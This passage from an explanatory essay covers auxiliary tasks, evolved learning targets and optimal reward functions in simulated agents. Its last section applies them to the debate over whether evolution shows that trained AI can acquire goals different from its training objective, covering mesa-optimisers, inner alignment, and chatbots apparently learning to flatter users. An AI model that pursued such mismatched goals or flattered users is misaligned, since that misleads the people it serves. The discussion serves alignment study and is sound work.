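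UNREAL combines several additions, so its overall score doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. In the same paper, Jaderberg and colleagues also gave the basic agent one extra task at a time on three of the maze levels. Learning to control changes in the pixels worked better than learning to predict them, and predicting them worked better than learning to reconstruct the current image. Reconstruction sped up learning at first but left the agent with a lower final score than it reached with no extra task. They suggest that reconstruction made the network focus on parts of the image irrelevant to reward. The one-weight example shows the same pattern of early benefit and later harm. It also resembles what happened to the evolved animats, whose foraging improved early in life and then declined as they kept learning to predict.

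In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018), Yunshu Du, Wojciech Czarnecki, Siddhant Jayakumar and colleagues proposed using the auxiliary task only when it doesn't work against the main one. At each step, the program calculates the direction in which each task would move the shared weights, and it ignores the auxiliary task if the angle between the two directions is more than 90 degrees. In the one-weight example, it would use the auxiliary error while the weight was above 3 and ignore it below 3, so the weight would continue to 0. Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, a version of the method that also scales the auxiliary task's influence according to the angle ends at a point where a further small step can't lower the main error. They don't prove that it gets there faster. They tested the method on image classification, a small grid world and Atari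 games.

The test measures only the effect of the next step, so it can reject an auxiliary task whose benefit comes later, once the hidden units it has built become useful. It also needs a reliable main gradient for comparison. An agent that hasn't found any reward yet barely has one, although this is when another source of learning could help it most. The animats never had a main gradient, so a program running the grid world couldn't have applied the test to them. Selection removed the lineages in which the two tasks conflicted, and many animats foraged badly in the process.

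What the agent predicts also matters. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Claas Voelcker and colleagues (2024) compared reconstructing the observation with predicting the network's own hidden representation of the next state. They analysed both mathematically in simple linear models, then tested their conclusions in ordinary neural networks, with and without distractions in the input. Predicting the hidden representation helped more when added to learning from reward, but reconstruction could provide more useful features when it was the only source of learning. A plausible reason is that reconstruction forces the network to keep everything in the observation, which is wasteful when rewards already indicate what matters but safer when nothing does. A network that predicts its own representation can do so perfectly by making every representation identical, so it needs something else, such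 as reward, to keep them distinct.

In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Scott Fujimoto and colleagues trained the shared part of their agent's network on prediction alone. It learns to predict the next reward, its own representation of the next state and whether the episode will end, while separate parts learn from reward how to value and choose actions. With the same settings, the agent was competitive on both robot-control tasks and Atari games. Because the predictions include reward, much of what the shared part learns is about the main task by design. The animats, by contrast, predicted only where food would appear, not whether they were about to eat.

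The success of auxiliary tasks doesn't confirm the 1994 result, even though both involve prediction and a shared hidden layer. In these agents, a single process adjusts the same weights to reduce both errors. The agents don't reproduce, so there are no inherited starting weights for selection to adjust and no mutated offspring for learning to protect. When an auxiliary task helps, it improves the trained agent itself, not just the average of a population. Designers partly take the place of selection by trying different auxiliary tasks and values of λ and keeping the ones that lead to higher scores.

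## Learning targets and rewards chosen by selection

Designers who add an auxiliary task to an agent have to guess which task will help, as Nolfi, Elman and Parisi did when they chose prediction. If animals inherit the objective they learn from, selection can make this choice instead. An objective that leads animals to learn useful things spreads because those animals have more offspring. In several experiments, selection settled on objectives that didn't match fitness, even though fitness alone decides which objectives survive.

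Inherited objectives also provide something that Hinton and Nowlan's model takes for granted, an organism's ability to recognise a good network when it finds one. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an innate way to judge how its actions affect its fitness, such as pain, and that this must evolve along with the behaviour. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. Their simulated animals generated their own reward signal, and learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

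### Networks that generate their own targets

Nolfi and Parisi (1996), in *Learning to Adapt to Changing Environments in Evolving Neural Networks*, gave a small wheeled robot a network in two parts. Both parts receive readings from the robot's front, back, left and right sensors. The acting part has two outputs that set the wheel speeds. The teaching part also has two outputs, which serve as the acting part's targets.

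The robot inherits all the weights, but only those of the acting part change during its life. They change by the same rule as in Kozielska and Weissing's model, except that the target is the output of the teaching part instead of the food's true quality. This target comes from the inherited teaching weights, not from an experimenter, and selection acts on those weights only through how well the robot performs.

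The robots had to find an invisible target, 2 cm across, in an arena of 60 by 20 cm, so they needed to explore as much of the floor as possible. The arena's walls were either dark, which the sensors detect from about 1 cm away, or white, which they detect from about 6 cm. Near dark walls a robot should turn at the first faint signal, but near white walls it should ignore faint signals or it will never explore the edges. A robot had no advance information about which arena it would live in. But its average sensor reading was 0.11 in the dark arena and 0.24 in the white one, so the same teaching weights could produce different learning targets in each. According to Nolfi and Floreano, robots that learned did better than robots that couldn't, and each robot that learned did better in the arena where it had learned than in the other.

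The acting and teaching parts of such a network have the same inputs and layout, so an acting part that learned its targets perfectly would become a copy of the teaching part. If the teaching part were a good controller, its weights could have evolved directly in the acting part, and the network wouldn't need a second part or any learning. Nolfi and Parisi tested the teaching part as a controller by letting its outputs drive the wheels. The robots did significantly worse, so the teaching part didn't contain the behaviour that they ended up with.

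The robots also needed evolved starting weights to explore well. With random starting weights in the acting part and evolved teaching weights, robots reduced their learning error but stayed poor explorers all their lives. With evolved starting weights and random teaching weights, learning destroyed whatever skill they had at birth. Selection had adapted the learning target and the starting weights to each other. In the 1994 grid world, selection could adapt only the starting weights, because the experimenters had fixed the learning task.

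Before any learning, these robots explored less well than robots evolved without learning. But they moved in a way that made their sensor readings differ more between the two arenas, which helped the teaching part produce suitable targets for each arena. So selection had also influenced what the robots experienced, and therefore what they could learn.

### Why the best target isn't the desired output

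The teaching outputs made poor motor commands, which agrees with a more general finding in *Good teaching inputs do not correspond to desired responses* (Nolfi and Parisi, 1994). Nolfi and Parisi used evolution to select targets for networks whose behaviour partly determines their next inputs. They found that it was better to teach a network a different output from the one they wanted it to produce.

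They explain this by two effects of a target. Training on a target brings the network's output closer to it, which is the usual purpose of teaching. It also changes how the network behaves, and therefore what it will experience and learn from next. A target equal to the desired output might serve the first purpose perfectly and still lead to poor experience. The evolved targets seemed to be a compromise between teaching the desired output and leading the network to useful experience.

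A made-up example shows how this can happen. A robot starts with a speed of 0.1 and should reach 0.5 after four days. It learns only when it comes across something new, so a faster robot learns more. Each day its speed y closes a fraction y of the gap to the target T, so the new speed is y + y(T − y). At a speed of 0.1 the robot closes a tenth of the gap, and at 0.4 it closes four tenths.

| | Start | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
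|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Target of 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The wrong target brings the robot much closer to the right speed. This is partly because the target is exaggerated, which helps any learner that has too little time. If the robot covered a tenth of the distance to its target every day regardless of its speed, it would reach 0.24 with the correct target and 0.31 with the exaggerated one. The rest of the difference arises because a robot that speeds up early has more to learn from afterwards.

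On the fifth day, a target of 0.7 would take the robot past the desired speed, to 0.59. If the target changed to 0.5 at that point, the robot would reach 0.49 and settle. Nolfi and Parisi found a similar shift when they let the evolved targets change during learning. Early on, the targets mainly changed the network's experience, and later they mainly corrected its output.

### Whether self-teaching beats a fixed network

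The robots needed to adapt because the walls could be dark or white. In 1993, Nolfi and Parisi had also reported an advantage for self-teaching networks in a grid world whose rules never changed, which is harder to explain. Robinson and Bullinaria re-examined this claim in *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*. They mention that Williams and Bounds had analysed a similar task in 1993 and found that simple networks without a hidden layer did better than larger self-teaching ones.

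In Robinson and Bullinaria's simulation, an animal lives on a 20-by-20 grid and uses one unit of energy a day. A piece of food provides 35 units, and the animal can store at most 100. A year has 600 days, with plenty of food in summer and none in winter. To survive the winter, the animal has to bury food in summer and dig it up later. Fitness is the number of days it survives, up to 5,000.

When the animals had inputs for the position of the nearest food, the time of year and their own energy, self-teaching made no significant difference across 20 runs. Fixed networks did just as well and evolved as fast. A fixed rule was enough because the animals could tell from their inputs whether to bury food or eat it.

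Robinson and Bullinaria then removed the season and energy inputs. Food now looked the same in summer and winter, so a network with fixed weights and no memory had to treat it the same way in both. Fixed networks evolved to eat everything they found and survived for about 410 days. Self-teaching networks buried food early in life, then switched to eating it, and survived for about 450 days. The difference is significant, but 40 extra days is only slightly more than one piece of food provides.

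The self-teaching networks in this experiment had a single learning rate for all their weights, and they could switch from burying to eating only once in a lifetime. When Robinson and Bullinaria let a separate learning rate evolve for each weight, the animals could switch back and forth over the years, and they regularly reached the limit of 5,000 days.

So the advantage disappears when a fixed network has the information it needs, and it can become very large when it doesn't. But the animals' changing weights worked as a kind of calendar, and the animals learned little about their world. Robinson and Bullinaria say that a fixed network able to contain a timer would quite likely survive just as long. Comparing self-teaching networks with fixed networks that have some memory would show whether the self-generated targets are useful for anything besides keeping time.

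### What happens after the tested lifetime

Selection can adapt a learning objective only to lifetimes as long as those used during evolution. In *Robustness in the long run*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag evolved self-teaching robots for the arena with changing walls, then kept them running past that lifetime. During evolution, a robot's life lasted ten epochs of up to 500 steps each. An epoch ended early if the robot found the target, for which it received a score, or hit a wall, for which it received nothing.

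Many robots that behaved well for ten epochs began to crash soon afterwards, one of them right after the tenth. The best robots from the runs hit a wall in about 400 of 1,000 epochs on average, and the most reliable one crashed 142 times. Nolfi and Parisi had said that their evolved networks inherited an ability to reach desirable stable states. Godzik and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the original results, because scores varied greatly with the starting positions, so their robots may not have been equivalent to the originals. But we should expect such crashes if the teaching part makes a poor controller. The acting part becomes more like the teaching part the longer a robot learns, and selection never acts on the end of that process.

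Godzik and colleagues replaced the self-generated targets with prediction. A second network predicted the next sensor readings, and its errors changed the weights of the whole system, including those leading to the wheels, which learning never changed in the 1994 simulations. Eight of the 11 best robots, one from each run, never crashed in 1,000 epochs, or in longer tests of up to 50,000. The other three began to hit dark walls after 700 to 800 epochs.

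One reason may be that the real sensor readings are always available to correct a prediction. Far from any wall, the readings are close to zero and the network predicts this correctly, so its weights hardly change. A self-teaching network has no such external check on its targets. However, the predicting robots also learned slowly. They behaved almost the same in both arenas until Godzik and colleagues left them in one kind for 100 epochs at a time, so some of their stability may come from learning less.

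### The optimal reward problem

A target specifies what a network's output should be, whereas a reward only scores what happened, so the agent has to work out what to do. Rewards are therefore closer to what animals seem to learn from, such as pleasant tastes and pain. An outer search can choose rewards in the same way it chooses targets.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced a framework for this, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out in more detail with Jonathan Sorg. It has five parts:

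- A is the agent, meaning a particular learning algorithm with all its settings.
- P is the distribution of environments that the agent might live in.
- h is the history of one life, with everything the agent observes and does.
- F is the fitness function, which gives each complete history a number, such as the number of meals in it.
- R is the set of reward functions that the agent could have.

The optimal reward function r* is the one in R whose learner earns the most fitness on average:

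r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)]

The average E covers both the choice of environment and the chance events in a life. The agent learns from the reward r and never receives the fitness F. The outer search scores each reward by the fitness the agent reaches over a life of learning from that reward.

One member of R is the fitness-based reward, which translates fitness directly into reward. If fitness is the number of meals, this reward might be 1 for every meal and 0 otherwise. By definition, the optimal reward does at least as well, because the search could always pick the fitness-based one. Whether another reward does better, and by how much, depends on the agent and has to be found by experiment.

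### An experiment with food in boxes

One experiment by Singh and colleagues takes place on a 6 by 6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, so there are six arrangements, and each agent lives its whole life in one of them. A closed box always contains food. After the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat in that step or the food escapes. The open box then has a 10% chance of closing at every step. An agent's fitness is the number of meals it eats.

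The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation. This number, Q, estimates the future reward that will follow from the action, with later rewards counting for less. After each action the agent adjusts the estimate:

new Q = (1 − α)Q + α(r + 0.99 × the best Q in the next situation)

Here r is the reward and α the learning rate. All the estimates start at random values between −0.001 and 0.001.

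Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and on the state of the two boxes, but not on the agent's location. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of random exploration for each function. In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The table lists the reward functions that led to the most meals.

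| Situation | Food always: best reward | Food always: best fitness-based reward | Food delayed: best reward | Food delayed: best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
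| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both versions, the best reward made agents eat more over their lives than the best fitness-based reward did. The best reward favours opening boxes, even though opening a box adds nothing to fitness by itself. When food is delayed, the fitness-based reward is −0.01 at every step in the first half of life, whatever the agent does, so the agent learns nothing from it. Under the best reward, opening a box brings −0.01 instead of −0.05, so the agent learns where the boxes are and how to reach them, and can start eating as soon as food appears.

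The best reward is also higher for a meal when both boxes are open. Agents with this reward run back and forth between the boxes, which yields more food in most arrangements. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly wait beside one box until it closes.

Some of the 54,000 reward functions encouraged opening boxes too much. They led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents often didn't stop to eat. To be useful, a reward for something other than fitness has to be the right size as well as the right kind.

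How well the fitness-based reward works depends heavily on the learner. Singh and colleagues found that giving 0 to a hungry agent worked far worse than giving −0.005, although adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. The difference arises because the agent's table of estimates starts near zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of 0.001 falls to about 0.0005 after one step that brings −0.005, if the best estimate for the next situation is also 0.001. A few more such steps take it below zero. Untried actions, whose estimates are still near zero, then look better, so the agent tries them. A reward of 0 gives the agent no such push to explore.

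### Why an unlimited agent would gain nothing

A reward that differs from fitness can help a limited agent. If the agent's life is short, it has no time to learn from rare meals which actions lead to food, and a reward for opening boxes shortens the search. If it plans only three steps ahead and the nearest meal is five steps away, every plan has the same value under a reward for meals, but a small reward for reaching a box three steps away would give it a reason to go there. If it can't remember which corners it has checked, a reward for moving on may keep it from waiting in an empty one.

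None of this would help an agent without limits. Let V be the highest average fitness that any way of choosing actions from past observations achieves over the environments in P. An unlimited agent with the fitness-based reward would know P, work out the best way to act before its first step, and achieve V. No other reward could do better, because whatever reward an agent learns from, it still chooses its actions from its past observations, and no way of doing so achieves an average above V.

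An agent can fall short of this even if it eventually learns the best behaviour. With unlimited time, Q-learning under the conditions of the box experiment would find the best way to collect its discounted rewards, but the meals missed during learning would still lower the agent's fitness. Q-learning also gives less weight to later meals, whereas F counts all meals equally. The abstract of a grant on optimal rewards, listed on Grantome, accordingly links the case for such rewards to agents with limited computing power.

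### Outer searches without a fixed list

Trying 54,000 reward functions one by one is feasible only in a tiny world. Barto (2010) instead used the gradient of the agent's fitness with respect to its reward function, which measures how a small change in the reward would affect fitness by altering what the agent learns and does. Starting from random reward functions, this method found high-performing ones in three small worlds, including the one with boxes.

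A designer could choose an agent's auxiliary prediction targets in the same way. A few adjustable numbers would specify the target, for example which signal to predict and how far ahead. The agent would learn for a while from both the main task and the prediction, and the outer search would then adjust the target to improve later performance on the main task. This search could keep a target that does slight harm at first but helps later, which the method of Du and colleagues would reject. However, each change to the target would require many more learning steps.

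In these searches a designer still defines fitness. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation in which no designer does, and agents have to maintain their energy to live longer and have more offspring. They inherit their parent's reward function with mutations and learn from it by reinforcement learning. From random starting points, populations evolved a positive reward for food, as one would expect. The reward for moving became slightly negative in some cases and strongly positive in others.

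A positive reward for moving is surprising because it can make agents waste energy by moving too much. It might correct for a learner that would otherwise explore too little, as the small penalty for hunger does in the box experiment. But an evolved reward isn't necessarily the best one available, and this one might do mild harm that selection is too weak to remove, since an agent that moves too much may still find enough food to reproduce. To find out, one could take agents with a strongly positive reward for moving, change that reward to slightly below zero, leave everything else the same, and count their offspring.

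### Pointing towards fitness, or correcting for the learner

An objective can be useful because it points towards fitness, or because it corrects for a particular learner's limits and starting point. Take a learner with a single weight that starts at w₀ and covers a share d of the distance to a target c during its life. If fitness is highest at E, the best target is the one that brings the weight exactly to E:

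c = w₀ + (E − w₀)/d

With E at 0, a learner that starts at 5 and covers half the distance to its target does best with a target of −5. This corresponds to the compensated genotype, but with the target shifted instead of the starting point. If the learner covers 80% of the distance, the best target is −1.25, and if it covers all of it, the best target is 0. The best target therefore approaches the fitness optimum as the learner covers more of the distance.

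A correction also has to suit the starting point. A learner that starts at −5 with a target of −5 never moves, whereas a target of 0 would take it halfway to E. If learners' starting points are spread evenly around E, the best target for the group is E, because any other target would shift the whole group to one side. An outer search can therefore use a correction only when the learners share a consistent bias. The learners in the box experiment share one because every table starts near zero.

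Most real objectives contain some of each. A reward for opening boxes carries information about the world, because food comes only from boxes in all six arrangements. It would probably help many kinds of learner that have too little time to discover this themselves. The penalty of 0.005 for being hungry carries no such information. Under this penalty, an agent that stayed hungry forever would have a long-run total of −0.5. If its table started at −1 instead of zero, untried actions would therefore look worse than familiar ones, and the penalty would no longer encourage exploration.

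Giving the same objective to a different learner tests whether it is useful in general or only to learners that evolved with it. The evolved teaching weights failed this test when Nolfi and Parisi combined them with random starting weights. Prediction in the grid world also failed, because it helped animats whose ancestors had learned to predict but harmed those whose ancestors had not.

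## What the simulations can say in the argument from evolution to AI goals

Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception and many choose to have no children. Some writers on AI safety take this as a warning that training an AI on one objective may produce an AI that pursues a different one. The grid world has a similar mismatch, because selection favoured eating while learning reduced prediction error.

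### The argument from evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent, the step-by-step lowering of error that backpropagation makes possible, is an optimiser because it searches through settings of the weights. The network it produces may be one too, for example if it compares plans before acting. The base objective is then the one training uses to score the network, and the mesa-objective is the one the network uses to choose between plans. Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whichever one training happened to find that made the network score well.

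They illustrate the danger with an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. During training, every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent that seeks red things will skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues then describe evolution in the same terms. Selection is the outer optimiser, and its objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of an organism's genes that it and its relatives pass on. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that selection has favoured. Humans also plan, and a plan can go against fitness, as when someone decides not to have children. In a footnote, they say they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.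 They offer it mainly to explain the concepts, but also to some extent as proof that such a mismatch can happen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the analogy more heavily in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of its online supplement, explains how they think the mismatch arises. A squirrel that stored nuts to have young in spring would need to understand winter, food and mating. Squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have evolved such a brain, and an urge to hoard nuts was much easier to evolve. Similarly, it was easier for selection to link pleasure to sweetness than to nutrition, and this worked until people invented junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to strengthen whichever mechanism is the easiest way to improve behaviour immediately. They suggest that this is how chatbots acquired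 something like an urge to flatter their users. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares added that the gap between what humans pursued and what kept them healthy was small at first and grew large as technology improved.

People don't pursue genetic fitness, but this supports the argument from evolution to AI goals only if gradient descent resembles natural selection in whatever respect produced that result.

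### Starting points and trained networks

The AI researcher Quintin Pope has argued since 2022 that evolution is not evidence about AI goals. He also makes this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), which mainly disputes a forecast that AI abilities will suddenly spread to many new areas while safety methods fail.

In another 2023 essay, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope compares a human's genome to an AI's training code, since both determine how learning works, and the brain's connections to the network's weights, since both store what the learner has picked up. Natural selection changes the genome and has little direct influence on what a brain learns, whereas gradient descent changes the weights themselves. Selection therefore acted on how people learn and what they find rewarding, but never directly on their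 goals.

Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have favoured reward systems that led people to value it. An AI will presumably have a concept of human values while it is still being trained.

Pope also disputes the usual comparison between ancestral and modern humans, which treats the ancestral world as training and the modern world as deployment. Each person starts learning afresh, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data, and we should expect them to differ more than one trained system does in two settings. People like ice cream, for example, because they eat it and find it rewarding. Pope concludes that developers shouldn't reward AI for bad actions, though he grants that this isn't easy, because they often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

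### Rejoinders to Pope

Pope's distinction between levels does not undermine the maze example, because a single process adjusts the agent's own weights and the agent can still learn to seek red things instead of doors. But the example is hypothetical, so it shows that a mismatch is possible without evolution's two levels and gives little evidence about how often to expect one.

Pope also claims that once we know why something happened in evolution, and that AI development lacks the same cause, we can learn nothing more about AI development from it. He imagines a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn almost nothing from those explosions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, since the exact mechanism rarely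 carries over. A reply to Mowshowitz defends the example as a pair of situations that look alike but have completely different causes, which leaves open whether evolution and AI development are such a pair.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but don't find it reassuring. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their supplement, they write that natural selection had to build a whole brain from a small genome. Looking friendly helped our ancestors survive, and genes for real friendliness were a simple way to achieve it. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly, so it has less need for a simple solution and might produce friendly behaviour in some other way. Their argument is speculative, but it shows that finer control over a network's weights doesn't guarantee better control over its goals.

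Writers also disagree about which process in AI corresponds to which in nature. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution, and what a trained model picks up from the examples in its input to learning. He points out that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait under selection follows the gradient of fitness. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* takes the opposite view, closer to Pope's. On this view, selection shapes a brain's architecture, its starting parameters and its way of learning, and gradient descent is one way of learning that a designer might pick.

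The question came up again once developers began training models to reason at length before answering. In the comments on Pope's essay, one reader asks whether such reasoning brings back evolution's two levels. Another replies that training can adjust a model based on the content of its reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot pass an animal's experiences to its offspring through their genes.

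Other critics dispute the premise that evolution failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) argues that human intelligence enormously increased fitness. If intelligence usually worked against reproduction, we might expect to find ruins left by earlier intelligent species that died out. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of objection in *A lot of people want kids*. They imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to disease. They think most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that people care about their children and not about their genes. The size of the human population measures how well selection has done so far, whereas the thought experiment is about what people would do if their children no longer had to carry their genes.

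### Matching the grid world to AI training

Nobody in this debate seems to have used the Nolfi, Elman and Parisi simulations, so critics have not yet tested the comparison that follows. It depends on whether AI training corresponds to selection, as Hubinger et al. and Buckman say, or to lifetime learning, as Pope says.

| In the grid world | If AI training corresponds to selection | If AI training corresponds to lifetime learning |
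|---|---|---|
| Selection of the 20 best foragers | Gradient descent | Developers' choice of network, starting weights and training method |
| Food eaten | The training objective | What developers want from the trained model |
| Inherited weights | The trained weights | The weights before training |
| Backpropagation during life | Whatever the model learns while in use | Gradient descent |
| Prediction error | Whatever this later learning improves, if anything | The training objective |
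| No counterpart | A goal that the model pursues | A goal that the model pursues |
| No counterpart | Use in conditions unlike those in training | Use in conditions unlike those in training |

What the gap between food and prediction stands for depends on which process in the simulations is compared to AI training. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, which is matching the training objective to what the programmers intend, from inner alignment, which is matching the network's own objective to the training objective. If AI training corresponds to lifetime learning, the gap in the grid world is a failure of outer alignment, like the gap between a developer's aim of building a useful assistant and the objective of predicting text. The argument from evolution is mainly about inner alignment, for which the grid world has no good counterpart.

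Selection also had far more influence over the animats than it has over humans. The animats' genome contains one number for every weight, so it doesn't have to compress a brain into a few genes. Selection alone sets the 14 weights that lead to the actions, because learning never changes them. An animat goes through 5,000 learning steps for each round of selection, whereas Pope estimates about 1.2 billion for a human, assuming two updates a second over a generation of 20 years. Even if selection could make a mismatched objective useful under these conditions, it may fail to do so where it has less influence.

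The philosopher Daniel Grimmer has a formula for the Baldwin effect that makes the arrangement easier to see. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, every failure at a task during childhood carries a risk of death. The chance of surviving childhood is the product of the chances at each step, so its logarithm is a sum over the whole course of learning. Selection then favours starting weights and learning rules that make this sum large. In his basic model, learning improves the same quantity that the sum adds up. For the animats, we have to use two quantities. If F(w) is the food an animat can expect to eat in one step with weights w, then selection favours starting weights w₀ that make

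F(w₀) + F(w₁) + F(w₂) + … 

large. Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights after each learning step, which changes them by −r∇P, as before, to reduce the prediction error P.

Food doesn't appear in the learning rule and prediction error doesn't appear in the sum, but selection can still affect the outcome through the starting weights, w₀, which determine the path that learning takes.

### The case for worrying about a mismatch

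Someone who accepts the argument from evolution can point to the learning rule. However long selection for food continued, learning still reduced prediction error, even late in life, when this made the animats worse at foraging. In Carse and Oreland's replication, the best animats from learning and non-learning populations ate about the same amount, so an observer who saw only the scores couldn't have told which were learning to predict. Similarly, we can't tell from a model's high test score what process inside the model produced it.

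The grid world also shows that Pope's advice to avoid rewarding bad actions is not always enough. When the best animats from the non-learning population began to learn, they ate much less, although nothing had rewarded them for moving away from food. Gradient descent adjusted the shared hidden units directly, as Pope says it does in an AI, but this gave no control over behaviour that the error didn't measure. An AI whose training also scores its actions has some protection that the animats lacked, but only for the kinds of action the training covers.

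The animats kept learning to predict because the program allowed nothing else. Selection couldn't make food the learning objective instead, so the result isn't evidence that it would have kept prediction if it could have changed it. The evolved teaching weights and rewards are better evidence, because an outer search chose those objectives and they still differed from fitness. But the difference often helped a limited learner achieve higher fitness. The evolved objectives therefore support the claim that an outer process need not give a learner the same objective it selects for, but not the further claim that the result will be bad by the outer process's standard.

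### The case for discounting a mismatch

Someone who rejects the argument can point to the combined effect of evolution and learning. Selection changed the starting weights until learning to predict helped with foraging. Prediction had nothing to do with eating in itself, but it became useful because selection acted on its effects over whole lives. To know whether a mismatch between two objectives does harm, we therefore have to look at the starting point and the path of learning as well as the objectives.

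Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar arrangement more generally. A slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, responds to real outcomes. It trains and constrains a faster inner process, which may be following a misguided objective. On this view, we should expect such a system to produce a mismatch between human desires and genetic fitness, and the system can work well as long as the outer process keeps correcting the inner one.

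The genetic algorithm, however, had to test 5,000 complete lives, 100 animats in each of 50 generations, and it discarded 80 of every 100 animats. Pope stresses that AI development doesn't work like this. Developers get the most capability from one large training run, he writes, not from splitting their computing power among millions of small ones. They do test their methods on smaller models first. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. But a small model may not show how training will affect a large one's behaviour in situations that only the large one can handle.

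This makes it hard to combine Pope's reply with the reassuring result. If AI training lacks an outer process that repeatedly tests complete learners, the human mismatch is weaker evidence about AI, as he says, but AI training also lacks the process that made prediction safe for the animats. Developers would need some other way to make the training objective match the behaviour they want, such as training on that behaviour directly.

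The benefit of learning also depended on what the animats had to predict. Changing the direction in which they had to predict the angle was enough to make learning harmful. An AI company that had thoroughly tested a training method couldn't assume that the results would hold if it changed the objective.

### Learning to predict is not wanting to predict

The argument from evolution is about goals, and the animats probably have none in the relevant sense. Hubinger and colleagues compare a system that merely has useful effects to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. An animat's network doesn't compare possible actions or choose the one with the best predicted result. The procedure that changes the weights uses the prediction error, but the network doesn't use it to decide where to go.

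Pope makes the same distinction for language models and for people. He writes that predicting text is something language models do and not something they want to do. Human brains also learn to predict what they will see, but people don't sit in dark rooms to make this easier. He later qualified the example by adding that someone who has often had bad experiences in unpredictable places may come to dislike such places for their own sake. Reducing an error can therefore lead to a preference for situations with less error, but it doesn't have to.

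Standing still would have made prediction easy, so it would have been the animats' version of the dark room. The evolved animats instead walked about and ate hundreds of pieces of food. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the objective it appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour. For an evolved animat this would be something like reaching food, which is close to what selection favoured. The animats' behaviour therefore gives little sign of a mismatched goal, although there was a mismatch in how they learned.

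A stronger test would need agents that can make plans, including plans to give up food for easier predictions. If such agents evolved to do this, the result would bear directly on the argument.

### The missing change of environment

Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about what happens when circumstances change, as when sweetness stopped being a good sign of nutrition. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, distinguishes two kinds of solution. Some fit past challenges closely and can fail when the environment changes, while others capture the structure of a challenge and work across its variations. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi tested their animats only under the rules they had evolved with, so the results don't show how well the animats would forage if the rules changed.

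An experimenter could easily test this by swapping the two turning commands after the animats had evolved, so that the code for a right turn made the animat turn left. One group would live half their lives in the old world and then enter the new one with learning switched off, like a trained AI that meets new conditions with fixed weights. A second group would be born in the new world and learn there from the start, which is how Pope describes modern humans. A third would move halfway through life and keep learning. Animats from a population that had never learned would show how much of the loss came from the swap itself.

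If the animats born in the new world foraged much better than those that arrived with fixed weights, Pope would be right, at least in this simulation, that the two situations need separate treatment. If learning to predict in the new world made foraging worse, then selection had made prediction helpful for eating in a way that depended on the old rules. That result would support part of the worry about changed environments, but it would show that the animats had become worse at finding food, not that another goal had replaced finding food.
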